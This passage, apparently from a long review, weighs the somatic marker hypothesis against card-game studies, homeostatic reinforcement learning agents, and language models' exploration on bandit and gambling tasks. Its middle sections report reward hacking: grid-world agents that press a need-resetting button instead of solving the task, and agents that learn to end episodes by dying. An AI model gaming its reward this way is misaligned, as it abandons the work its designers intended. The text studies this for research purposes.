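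If the shuffle puts deck B's big penalty on the first card, the bodiless learner's estimate for the deck drops from 0 to −115. Even nine wins in a row then raise it only to about 17, so the program never develops a preference for the deck that it would later have to unlearn.

This is the most damaging result for the somatic marker explanation of the game. The shuffled decks have the same averages as the original ones, and players still can't calculate them. If people need markers to choose under uncertainty, patients who lack them should still do badly. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, especially with patients, who are hard to recruit in large numbers. But the same kind of patient fails the original game and manages the shuffled one, and only the order of the cards differs.

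Among other answers, Bechara and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that many patients with vmPFC damage, including Elliot, do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also requires people to give up a rule that used to work. Maia and McClelland replied that the sorting test requires a different kind of change. A person who has been sorting by colour has to start sorting by shape, and this switch depends on the outer side of the frontal lobes. In the gambling task, the person keeps choosing among the same decks, but the decks' values change.

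Another answer was that the patients do react to losses. After a large penalty they leave the deck, as healthy players do, but they come back sooner and more often. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis by Stout, who fitted a mathematical model to such patients' choices and concluded that they were guided by the latest result instead of all the results so far. This resembles the program with a learning rate of 0.5, but that program would have trouble with the shuffled decks too. If the big penalty came first, its estimate for deck B would drop to −575 and be back up at about 58 after four wins. Giving recent cards too much weight may be part of the patients' problem, but it doesn't explain why shuffling helped them.

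In its most interesting answer, the Iowa group accepted the difficulty with reversals and counted it as evidence for its hypothesis. The group argued that a person needs an emotional stop signal, a somatic marker, to stop doing something that has been rewarded. The results with shuffled decks can't rule this out, but the argument makes the hypothesis much narrower. Damasio had proposed that markers cut down the options in complex decisions generally, such as choosing a restaurant. On this reading, the card game shows at most that markers help people drop a preference that is no longer rewarded.

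A low score at the game can also have other causes. Later studies found that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes, also do badly. The 1994 comparison group included people with such damage, but it had only nine members, whose damage was spread across three regions. Bechara and colleagues accept the later finding and attribute it to poor working memory. That is reasonable, but it means one can't infer that a player lacks somatic markers from a low score alone.

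### When a bodily warning is wrong

Even if the body influences choice, it may not improve it. In the Iowa group's own 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues note that emotions sometimes lead to bad decisions, and that patients without normal emotional reactions choose better than healthy people on certain tasks.

Some gambles can lose but are worth taking on average. Shiv and colleagues (2005) predicted that if fear of losing puts healthy people off such gambles, patients whose brain damage has blunted their emotions should make better decisions about them than healthy people do.

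This could happen if deck B's penalty were $500 instead of $1,250. Ten cards would then bring in $1,000 and cost $500, an average gain of $50 a card, twice as much as C or D. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program's estimate for B would reach 61 after nine wins, as before, and fall to about 15 after the penalty. If the program had already tried deck C many times, its estimate for C would be around 25, so it would abandon the best deck because of one bad card. A person who felt sick at the loss might well do the same.

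In the standard Iowa Gambling Task, the decks with the most alarming losses are also the worst ones, so a player who simply avoided large losses would score well. The task therefore can't show that bodily warnings can mislead people when the frightening option is the better one, as it sometimes is in investing or deciding whether to have an operation. A warning helps only if the person learned it from experience that fits the current choice.

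### Separating the body from the brain area

Bechara and colleagues asked their critics why, if the skin response is merely a result of knowing that a deck is bad, patients who knew which decks were bad did not have it. Maia and McClelland answered that the patients' brain damage may cut the connections from knowledge to choice and from knowledge to the body. The patients would then choose badly and fail to sweat, even if sweating had never helped anyone choose.

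The vmPFC could influence choices in two ways. In Damasio's body loop, it causes a reaction in the body, which then influences the choice. Alternatively, it could influence the choice directly and make the body react as a side effect. In both cases, damage to the region would lead to bad choices and a missing skin response, so having more patients with this damage play the game wouldn't show which account is right.

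Maia and McClelland give several reasons to prefer the direct route:

- The vmPFC has direct connections to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Neurons in the parts of the striatum that receive these connections reflect what the vmPFC sends them.
- Damage to those parts of the striatum causes trouble with reversals, just as damage to the vmPFC does.
- Rolls argued that it would be noisy and inefficient for the brain to send a signal out through the body and read it back again when it could use the signal directly.

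The last of these arguments is the weakest, because evolution produces many inefficient arrangements. The other two show that a route that bypasses the body exists and matters for reversals, but a bodily route could exist alongside it.

In the amygdala, the central nucleus helps produce bodily and reflex responses, while the basolateral part helps control learned actions, and damage can affect either without the other. The vmPFC contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, and an injury usually destroys several at once. Maia and McClelland think the vmPFC may be divided in a similar way, in which case the patients' two problems would occur together only because the damaged areas are close to each other. In 2005, they noted that nobody had yet tested this.

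People whose brains are intact but whose bodies respond weakly would provide a more direct test. In autonomic failure, the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure stop working properly, so the body hardly reacts to a possible loss. A spinal injury high in the neck cuts off many of the body's signals to the brain, though the vagus nerve, which runs outside the spinal cord, still carries signals from the heart and gut. If such people did badly at the card game despite sound reasoning, that would be strong evidence for the body loop.

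Good play by these patients would be harder to interpret because of the as-if loop, in which the brain represents a bodily change that doesn't happen. The patients can't have a marker for deck B from before the illness, because they had never seen the deck. But they may remember what losing money used to feel like, and the brain could attach a copy of that feeling to the deck. Damasio expected the body to matter little for most adult choices, so good play by these patients wouldn't surprise him.

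The as-if loop can be tested separately because it runs through the somatosensory cortices. Damage to those areas should impair choice even if the vmPFC is intact, and more than damage of similar size elsewhere. Comparisons among healthy people would be less informative. If people who are good at sensing their own heartbeat also chose better, the explanation might be that attentive people do well at both.

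Both sides agree that damage to the vmPFC can impair choice, and that patients may know what they should do and still not do it. *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, a later review by Fellows (2007), describes the effect of the damage as a problem with learning from value, and suggests that the region's information about value could influence behaviour through its connections with other parts of the cortex. This route would not require signals from the body. Maia and McClelland claimed only that the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis has other, arguably simpler explanations, not that they had disproved it. If Fellows is right, Elliot lost something closer to a working value function than to bodily signals, and a machine could have such a function without bodily responses such as sweating.

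## Whether homeostatic variables make trained agents choose better

The patient studies leave many questions unanswered, partly because a brain injury usually damages several things at once. Artificial agents are easier to study because a researcher can hide an agent's energy level, change its reward or stop it from dying while keeping everything else the same. If regulated internal variables improve choice, agents that have them should do better than otherwise identical agents that don't.

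But designers often make three changes together, and any of them could explain a difference between two agents:

- The agent observes its internal variables. The robot with the battery gauge gained from this alone, without having a drive.
- The agent's reward is the reduction of a drive, either instead of success at a task or on top of it. Like other reward shaping, this may speed up learning without changing the best policy.
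- The agent can die, so a bad enough internal state ends its run.

If every agent in an experiment has all three, the experiment can show that agents learn to regulate themselves, but not whether regulation improves their choices or which of the three matters.

### A balanced diet

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal that needed two nutrients, red and blue. Its neural network set the force at eight joints twenty times a second, so the animal had to learn how to walk as well as what to eat. The animal sensed its posture, the distance to the nearest food of each colour, and its own two nutrient levels.

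Both levels have a set point of 0, and the animal dies if either one leaves the range from −1 to 1. Each level falls by 0.00015 per step, and eating a ball of food raises the matching level by 0.1, so the animal can die from eating too much as well as too little. An animal that starts with both levels at 0 and eats nothing dies after about 6,700 steps, or five and a half minutes of simulated time.

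The drive is the sum of the two squared levels, and the reward is 100 times the amount by which the drive falls. If the blue level is −0.3 and red is in balance, a blue ball raises blue to −0.2 and gives a reward of 100 × (0.09 − 0.04) = 5. If blue is already at 0, the same ball gives a reward of −1.

Yoshida and colleagues report that in earlier work, walking, navigation and foraging all emerged in agents whose only objective was homeostasis. In the diet experiment, they also subtracted small penalties for tilting and effort from the reward to make training easier, but the reward still didn't specify how to walk or where to look for food.

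The researchers gave the animals three kinds of metabolism and the same reward formula. In one, the nutrients ran down separately, and the trained animals picked whichever colour they were short of. In another, a surplus of one nutrient made up for a shortage of the other, and the animals ate only when they were short of both. In the third, one nutrient never changed, so the animals could ignore it. When only unbalanced food was available, the three groups compromised in different ways, matching three patterns biologists have seen in locusts.

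This regulation is impressive, but every agent observed its nutrients, earned reward for reducing its drive and could die, so the experiment can't show what any one of these contributed. It was designed to test whether such agents eat like real animals, and it largely succeeded at that.

The test with unbalanced food gives better evidence about choice. After training, the researchers turned off learning and gave every ball the same contents, whatever its colour. If the contents are 80 per cent red, each ball adds 0.08 to the red level and 0.02 to the blue level. The animal uses up 1.2 of each over the 8,000 steps of the test. If it starts in balance, it must eat between 11 and 27 balls to survive, because it would die of too little blue if it ate fewer and too much red if it ate more.

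In mostly red conditions, animals with the separate nutrients ate more than the theory predicted. Yoshida and colleagues think that animals short of blue kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do, while their excess of red grew. The real errors may have been larger than the published averages, which include only animals that survived the test. In a follow-up that weighted the two nutrients unequally, fewer than ten of twenty animals survived on some foods, and the researchers omitted those results.

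This result qualifies one of the main arguments for internal variables. Lee and colleagues, whose framework appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2026, describe internal states as a "universal and valuable context", according to AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*. In the diet test, the animals' readings kept their meaning in changed surroundings, since a low blue level still meant a shortage of blue. But the effect of eating a blue ball had changed, and an accurate reading of hunger doesn't show which food will relieve it. An animal that kept learning might have found out, and Yoshida and colleagues suggest modelling this with further training in the new surroundings.

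### Hiding the internal readings

*EVAAA* (Essential Variables in Autonomous and Adaptive Agents; Lee et al., 2025) introduced a virtual world for testing agents that have to look after themselves. The four variables are satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage, and the reward depends only on them. The agent has a first-person view, smells resources, senses heat and collisions, and can move, turn or eat.

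Training begins in open fields with food and water. Later levels add obstacles, walls that hide resources, a predator, and a day-night cycle. The agents then face tasks they haven't practised. AlphaGalileo describes one in which the agent has to choose between resources according to its current needs, and another in which it risks injury to get a resource.

EVAAA also reports results for agents trained with one kind of input missing. Agents that couldn't see their surroundings failed to learn, and so did agents that couldn't observe their four internal variables. Removing the sense of smell did much less harm.

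This result shows that an agent with a homeostatic reward has to observe what it is regulating. The agents without internal readings still earned a reward that depended on the hidden variables. An agent that can't observe its energy would find that the same meal sometimes raises its reward and sometimes lowers it, with little to explain the difference. The result doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary task would choose better if it also had hunger.

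All the agents had the same variables and the same kind of reward, but how well they survived depended on the learning method. DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world and uses it to plan, survived longest at every level. DQN and PPO, two standard algorithms without such a model, survived well only on the easiest level. Eight human players had nearly perfect scores on the unfamiliar tasks, well ahead of every algorithm. Practising on harder levels didn't reliably help the agents with those tasks, including the simple choice between two resources.

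People bring a lifetime of experience to such a game, so the gap between people and agents doesn't measure how well either group learns from scratch. Still, the agents' trouble with unfamiliar tasks suggests that having needs isn't enough to make an agent adaptable. The differences between the algorithms suggest that, even among agents with the same needs, what an agent learns about its world matters a lot.

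### Being able to die

The four-legged animal's run ended when a nutrient level went out of range. Laurencon and colleagues' continuous-time agent kept learning even after its reserves fell below zero. Both learned to regulate themselves, so an agent evidently doesn't have to be mortal to learn this. The two studies differ in too many ways to settle whether mortality helps. For example, Laurencon and colleagues gave their agent a ready-made action for going to a resource, while the four-legged animal first had to learn to walk.

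Death in these simulations is also much milder than the irreversible death Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind, because the neural network keeps what it has learned and starts again in a new body.

Some agents in EVAAA learned to end an episode by dying. On one training level, all the food appeared in a single region chosen at random, and agents that couldn't find it learned to die, which gave them a fresh start. They later did the same in a Y-shaped maze. EVAAA defines its reward in two forms, one of which is a running penalty for distance from the set points. Under that penalty, dying can be the best available policy, as in the earlier case of the hungry agent with no food, because it lets the agent escape its needs without meeting them.

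As one remedy, Yoshida (2018) proposed in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment* that an agent should maximise its probability of surviving over many steps. Small risks add up under this objective. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 steps, while at 2 per cent the chance is about 13 per cent. Deliberately ending an episode would count as a failure, so the agent would have no reason to do it.

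### An agent that can satisfy itself

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), a single-author preprint, came closer to testing whether a drive helps with a task. Some agents earned reward only for completing the task, and others also earned it for reducing a drive. Metoyer also tested what happens when an agent can relieve its needs without doing anything useful. This is a form of wireheading, in which an agent raises its reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward.

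The agents had to solve two tasks in small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8x8, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridorS3R1, it had to unlock a door with a key and pick up a ball within 270 steps. In both tasks, it saw only a 7-by-7 window of squares. Success earned a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent finished.

The agent also has needs to explore, to grasp and to open. Each need starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. A view that is new in that episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key satisfies the need to grasp, and unlocking the door satisfies the need to open. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key straight away gives a reward of about 0.25 because it removes one of the three needs.

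In some runs, Metoyer turned an action that otherwise did nothing into a reset button that set all three needs to 0. All the agents learned with PPO, the algorithm also used to train the four-legged animal. Each run lasted two million steps and counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes over the last tenth of training.

Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO used normalisation. When PPO updates a policy, it estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and normalisation rescales these estimates within each small batch of experience. The button ruined learning in every setting:

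| Task | Growth of each need per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

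### Why the button should not have worked

The agents gave up the task even though pressing the button brought no more reward. Over an episode, the relief rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, by the same cancellation as in Keramati and Gutkin's identity. The final drive can't be negative, so the total reward from relief can't exceed 0.75, with or without discounting.

The first press, at the start, earns the whole 0.75. A second press on the very next step earns nothing, because the needs are still at 0. From then on, a press earns back only what the agent lost while its needs grew. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 during one step without a press, the agent loses 3 × (1/160)², or about 0.0001, and the next press earns the same amount back. The agent therefore earns at most 0.75 in an episode where it never completes the task, however often it presses.

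An agent that presses the button once and then solves the task earns far more. The shortest solutions in DoorKey had a median length of 17 steps, so with the press included, the agent finishes on step 18 and its task reward is worth about 0.82 after discounting. Adding the 0.75 from the button gives nearly 1.6, minus a little because the agent's needs grow on the way.

Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and calculating its reward with and without button presses. Wherever Metoyer had trained agents with the button, a solution with one or two presses earned at least 1.46 on every layout. An agent that cared only about reward and had learned to maximize it would therefore have pressed the button once or twice and then finished the task.

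So the agents failed to learn the policy that their own reward favoured. Abel and colleagues distinguish what a reward defines as best from whether it helps an agent find it, and this reward did almost nothing to help the agents find the policy it defined as best. Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments and assumed that the agent knows the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. Their partial view makes the task harder than the calculations suggest, but similar agents without the button usually solved it.

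### What the agents did

After training in DoorKey, the agents with the button pressed it on between 6 and 27 per cent of steps, depending on the setting. Choosing at random among seven actions would give 14 per cent. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but rarely opened the door, and their episodes usually ran close to the time limit.

The agents with the button had kept choosing almost at random. On the measure of randomness that Metoyer used, picking evenly among the seven actions scores 1.95. In the four DoorKey settings, the typical run scored between 1.84 and 1.94 with the button and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

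Metoyer suggested an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about once every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, each need rises to only about 0.04 in that time, and the drive to about 0.006. The agent therefore stays satisfied before it has learned anything and has almost nothing more to gain from relief. Its frequent presses still produce many small rewards, which may mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

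The training records fit this explanation. Of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically for the first time after about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 runs that reached it and still failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse. Most of these agents reached the goal by luck and never learned to do it again, so the button did not make them lose a skill they already had.

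A large enough penalty for pressing the button fixed the problem. Metoyer tested this in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation on. Agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 per press, and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1 or 1. A penalty of 0.1 is small compared with the reward for the task, but an agent that pressed at random would lose about 9 points per episode. With the 0.1 penalty, agents still learned more slowly than agents without the button, and in 7 of the 20 runs they still pressed it at least once per episode.

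In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011. The penalty that worked was well above this threshold and the one that mostly failed was just below it. Metoyer tested nothing in between, so it isn't clear whether a penalty has to make the button not worth pressing even for a perfect agent, or only has to cause large losses for an agent that presses it at random.

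### Whether the drive helped without the button

With normalisation on and slow-growing needs, agents with the drive solved DoorKey in all 20 runs, while agents with only the task reward solved it in 11. With normalisation off, the counts were 20 and 0. This is better evidence for a homeostatic reward than anything in the diet experiment, because these agents had an outside task and were compared with agents rewarded only for that task.

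But the needs contained useful information about the task. An agent can't solve DoorKey without picking up the key and opening the door, and Metoyer had chosen needs that rewarded exactly these actions. A designer who knows the necessary steps can reward them without any homeostasis.

To test whether the needs helped by creating urgency or only by hinting at useful actions, Metoyer stopped them from growing. Each need still began at 0.5, but once satisfied it stayed satisfied. Removing the growth didn't consistently slow learning. Agents first solved the task after about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 when needs grew by 1/160 per step and 222,000 when they grew by 1/640. Growing needs didn't make the trained agents' solutions any shorter either. In another control, agents earned a fixed bonus, not tied to any need, the first time they did each useful thing in an episode. They solved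 the task in all 20 runs.

The drive guided exploration even less well. When Metoyer kept only the need to explore, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs if the need grew slowly and in none if it grew four times as fast. Agents with an ordinary bonus for novel views solved it in 17. This experiment doesn't support Lee and colleagues' hope that internal needs will help agents decide when to explore. But it is only a partial test, because they propose using hunger to control how an agent explores, whereas Metoyer made exploration itself a need.

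Stronger needs could also make agents choose worse even when there was no button. Some agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly, because each pick-up satisfied the need to grasp. With normalisation on, this happened in none of the 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 per step, in 9 when they grew by 1/40 and in 18 when they grew by 1/30. The strategy was poor even for relieving needs, because the other two needs rose close to their maximum of 1 while the agent kept satisfying this one. That leaves a drive of about 2 and a total relief reward of about 0.75 − 2 = −1.25.

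The effect depended on details of training. With normalisation off, no agent with the drive got stuck in this way. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them later stopped. The task reward alone was enough for agents to solve KeyCorridor in every run, so the drive couldn't raise their success rate. They did first succeed sooner with the drive, after about 137,000 steps at the slowest growth rate instead of about 258,000.

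Metoyer is unusually open about failed predictions. The experiments didn't support 9 of the 23 hypotheses written down in advance, including that growing needs would speed up learning and that key-dropping would persist in the second task. Metoyer also expected a penalty of 0.1 to restore only about 3 of 20 runs. Another idea was that agents dropped the key out of a habit formed before they discovered the goal. If so, starting some of them in the room with the goal should have helped, but 10 of 20 still dropped the key repeatedly, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start.

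Readers have to trust Metoyer's dates, because no outside service recorded when the predictions were written. The program also failed to detect doors opening during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the world. Metoyer can't tell how much this error affected learning, but it doesn't affect the limit of 0.75, which holds whatever events the program detects.

### What small worlds can show

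In a small world, a researcher can work out what an agent should have done. Metoyer could search for the shortest solution to every layout and compare it with the agents' behaviour. In a large world, it would be hard to tell whether an agent that kept pressing the button had failed to learn or had correctly worked out that pressing was the best choice.

Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards as a safer target for agents, since an agent with limited relief to gain has less reason to go to extremes. Metoyer's result is a single clear case, but it is enough to show that limiting the reward from an exploit doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to do anything else.

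The failure rates probably won't carry over to larger agents. Even the key-dropping habit didn't carry over properly from one grid world to the other. Metoyer used essentially one version of PPO and didn't vary the setting that encourages random choices, although the agents with the button behaved almost at random. An agent that already has useful skills would reach the goal more often on its own, which might protect it, but it might also find a reset button faster and use it more skilfully. Metoyer speculates that similar competition between signals could arise in training language models, but stresses that none of the experiments test this directly.

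If a hand-picked drive helps an agent find a key in a small grid, that doesn't show that hunger would help a robot choose a supplier or an investment. Damasio's claim was about choices like these, where the right answer has little to do with the body.

### A comparison that could settle it

A better experiment would give every agent the same outside task, such as delivering parcels in a building with an unreliable battery. Any robot that ran out of charge would stop where it was. The researcher would then vary three things separately: whether the robot observes its charge, whether it also earns reward for keeping the charge near a set point, and whether an empty battery ends the run or only stops the robot until someone rescues it. This would give eight groups, all scored by the number of parcels delivered.

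Two more groups would rule out simpler explanations. Robots in the first would earn a one-time bonus for finding the charger, to test whether a hint works as well as a drive. Robots in the second would have a drive to regulate a number that rises and falls like the battery charge but affects nothing. If that drive helped as much as a drive to regulate the real charge, the benefit would come from having an extra signal during training rather than from regulating something the robot needs.

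After training, the researcher would move the chargers or make the battery drain faster, then test each robot with learning off and with learning on. The tests should also include choices that don't affect the charge, such as which of two senders to trust when the robot doesn't know either sender's record in advance. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that robots with a drive manage their batteries better.

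If observing the charge accounted for the whole gain, agents would need interoception but no drive. If the drive helped only early in training, and one-off bonuses helped as much, the drive would be a form of reward shaping. The results would support the view that regulated internal variables improve choice if robots with the drive still chose better after long training, in the altered building and on choices that don't affect the charge. None of these results would show whether a living body adds something more, because all the robots would be machines.

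The experiment needn't take long, at least in a small world. Metoyer ran 43 sets of 10 or 20 runs in under 13 hours on one ordinary computer. At that rate, ten groups of 20 runs would take about three hours.

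## Whether reward-trained agents fail when outcomes are uncertain

Language models do well at the Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that supplied most of the evidence for somatic markers. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a reworded version to 120 people and five models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. All five models scored significantly higher than the people. None of the models has a body or an internal variable to regulate, so the result counts against the view that good choices under uncertainty require one or the other.

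### Playing the card game without a body

The researchers turned the decks into treasure chests and changed the payoffs, so that the models couldn't simply rely on what they had read about the original game. As before, two of the four options lost points in the long run. Over 80 rounds, all the models except GPT-4o came close to the scores of two standard algorithms for this kind of problem.

To compare how the players learned, Li and colleagues fitted a formula to their choices. After each round, the value of the chest that the player has just opened becomes

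new value = A × old value + worth of the latest result

The values of the other chests are only multiplied by A. The researchers call A the learning rate, but a high A makes old results fade slowly, whereas a high learning rate made the bodiless program give recent cards more weight. After five rounds, a loss keeps 59 per cent of its weight if A is 0.9, but only 3 per cent if A is 0.5. The models had a higher A than the people, so the models' choices depended more on the whole record. Patients with vmPFC damage seem to do the reverse, since in Stout's analysis the latest result guided their choices.

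The models also picked the chest with the highest value more consistently than people did, and reacted more strongly to outcomes. All except GPT-4o gave losses more weight relative to gains than people did. These results describe behaviour and don't imply feeling, but they show that a program without a body can avoid losses at least as strongly as people do.

The comparison wasn't quite fair to the people. Before each choice, the researchers gave the model a list of all its earlier choices and their results, while the people saw each round's score and their total and presumably had to remember the rest. A player with a written record can add up what each chest has earned, which the Iowa group's healthy players couldn't do in their heads. The list may partly explain why the models forgot slowly. The new instructions also kept the loan of 2,000 and the hint that some options are worse than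 others, so a model may still have recognised the game.

These reservations weaken the claim that models handle uncertainty better than people. They give less support to the strict bodily view, because an agent with a good record of the past and no body still chose well. If the models' judgement comes from human writing, people with bodies may have helped form it, but the models still don't need bodies to use it.

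### Known odds and changing rules

The same five models also played the Cambridge Gambling Task, which tests choice under risk. A coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, and the player can see how many are red and how many are blue. The player guesses the colour of the box with the coin and bets 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of their points on the guess. Claude, DeepSeek and o4-mini scored higher than a second group of 120 people, GPT-4o matched the people, and Gemini scored lower. All five models nearly always guessed the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the boxes were split six to four.

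The models adjusted their bets less than people did. People bet about 25 per cent when the odds were close and much more when the odds were good. DeepSeek and o4-mini bet around 90 per cent whatever the odds, and Claude always bet more than 60 per cent. GPT-4o mostly stayed below 50 and Gemini below 30, although Gemini bet noticeably more when the odds were best.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the player wants. Suppose that six boxes are red and a player with 100 points bets on red. A bet of 95 per cent leaves 195 points six times in ten and 5 points otherwise, an average of 119. A bet of 25 per cent leaves 125 or 75, an average of 105. Always betting the maximum therefore gives the highest average score, but a single loss wipes out nearly everything. Betting a share of 2p − 1, where p is the chance of winning, gives the best typical result over many rounds. That share is 20 per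 cent with six red boxes and 80 per cent with nine, which is closer to what people did.

The players' instructions were to maximise their points, so the constant high bets of o4-mini and DeepSeek were reasonable. Gemini's low bets are harder to defend, since a large bet is correct under both strategies when nine boxes are red. Li and colleagues note that failing to adjust bets is a marker of cognitive dysfunction in people, seen in addiction and depression. A model that fails to adjust its bets may only be following its instructions more literally than a person would.

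In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which Elliot also passed, four models made more correct matches than a third group of 120 people, and DeepSeek did about as well as the people. Those four models made more errors by following the old rule after it had changed than by answering at random, while people did the opposite. The rule changes without warning, so even a perfect player makes one old-rule error per change, and these errors will be a large share of the total for a player who makes few others. The pattern therefore isn't clear evidence of rigidity, a classic sign of frontal damage.

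### Stating the right choice and taking another

With only four chests, a player can soon try them all. In a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines, an agent has a limited number of pulls to spend on options, called arms, that pay out at unknown odds. Exploration is harder there when the arms are many.

A well-known method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives every arm a score made up of its average payoff and a bonus for being unfamiliar. In a common version, the score is

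average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number on that arm. Suppose that arm A has averaged 0.6 over 20 pulls and arm B 0.5 over 2 pulls. A then scores about 1.16 and B about 2.26, so the method tries B again. Arms that the agent has never tried come before both. A greedy agent would stay with A.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models, on such problems. With 10 arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the arms on average, and the two larger ones 65 per cent. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried 45 per cent. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls and stayed with the best they had found.

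Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and act on them. The model identified the right arm in 87 per cent of its explanations. But even when its explanation was correct, it chose the greedy arm 58 per cent of the time and the right one only 21 per cent. They give the greedy share as 64 per cent in their introduction, so the exact figure is unclear. This is the knowing-doing gap, in which an agent states the right action and then takes another.

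The gap is narrower than it sounds, because the researchers counted a choice as greedy if it had the highest score among the arms already tried but not among all the arms. That can happen only when the best arm is one the model has never tried. So in most of these failures, the model worked out that it should try a new arm and then chose one it had already tried.

### What further reward training changes

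More reward training improved two language models' choices on bandit problems, which counts against the idea that reward-trained agents fail because reward cannot supply what a body supplies. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma models further on these problems, reinforcing the reasoning and choices that led to higher payoffs. Both models then came closer to the best possible play. The smallest model at first tried fewer of the arms, but its coverage then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting level. It also became less likely to copy the arm that appeared most often in its recent history.

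The smallest model also improved at noughts and crosses. Against an opponent that moved at random, its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. The evidence is partly indirect, because they measured the 87 per cent figure on the largest model but trained the smaller ones. Still, the smaller models explored more and chose better after training, even though they had no body and nothing to regulate.

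The training didn't make the models ideal explorers, and simpler remedies worked better. An extra reward of 1 for trying a new arm raised coverage from about 50 to 70 per cent. When forced to try every arm once at the start, the largest model nearly matched UCB. It could evidently choose well once it had the information, but didn't gather it on its own. Training a model to imitate UCB's choices also brought it to about UCB's level.

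Reward can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) put models into three text-based worlds without giving them a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and situations they discovered in up to 100 steps. Qwen3-4B, a small model, found 28.5 per cent on average before reinforcement learning on tasks and 18.8 per cent after it. An agent that earns reward only for finishing familiar tasks has little reason to explore, so the drop may reflect the choice of reward more than the limits of reward in general.

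### Whether newer models have the same gap

The models in these two main studies date from 2024 and early 2025. Work from 2026 still finds poor exploration, including in much larger models:

- *Two slot machines.* In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models learned slowly, chose rigidly and rarely rechecked the other option. Making their output more random changed how their behaviour looked, but not the underlying strategy. Slow learning may seem to contradict Li and colleagues' high learning rate, but their rate measures how slowly old results fade, so the two findings are compatible.
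- *Choosing a helper.* In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to delegate 50 tasks in turn to one of two other agents. It usually settled on one within a few rounds and stayed with it, even in many runs where the other was better.
- *Searching for a minimum.* *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked models to minimise a function that they couldn't see. They often moved in a nearly straight line, which either found a good answer quickly or committed them to a poor direction. The models included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

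A model may explore poorly because it does not know what to try, rather than because it fails to act on what it knows (a knowing-doing gap). *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the UCB test with three arms on Qwen 2.5-7B and on PaperGuide-7B, an agent trained to read research papers. Both models failed more often to identify the best arm than to choose it once they had identified it. Qwen 2.5-7B identified the best arm in 13.7 per cent of steps and chose it in 41.6 per cent of those. For PaperGuide-7B, the figures were 16.5 and 50.3 per cent.

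The closest evidence on frontier models supports the same conclusion. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compared what models said about exploring with how much information their choices gained, and found little or no relationship. Telling the models to explore made no difference, but giving them an outside estimate of uncertainty partly helped. The paper concludes that the models intend to explore but lack the competence. If so, their problem is different from Elliot's and more like that of a beginner who wants to run an informative experiment but picks a useless one.

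*STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that earlier studies of the gap can't show how much it hurts performance. An agent that runs a supply chain might write that a supplier is failing and still order from it. Measuring the effect of that mistake requires knowing how well an agent could have done with the same information. *STOCKTAKE* therefore compares models with a program that is given the same information and calculates the probability of each hidden cause. A model scores 0 if it does no better than a simple ordering rule that ignores the warning signs, and 1 if it matches the program. Separate measures record how soon the model detects a change and how often it acts on what it has detected. This kind of test could distinguish a model that resembles Elliot from one that misreads the situation.

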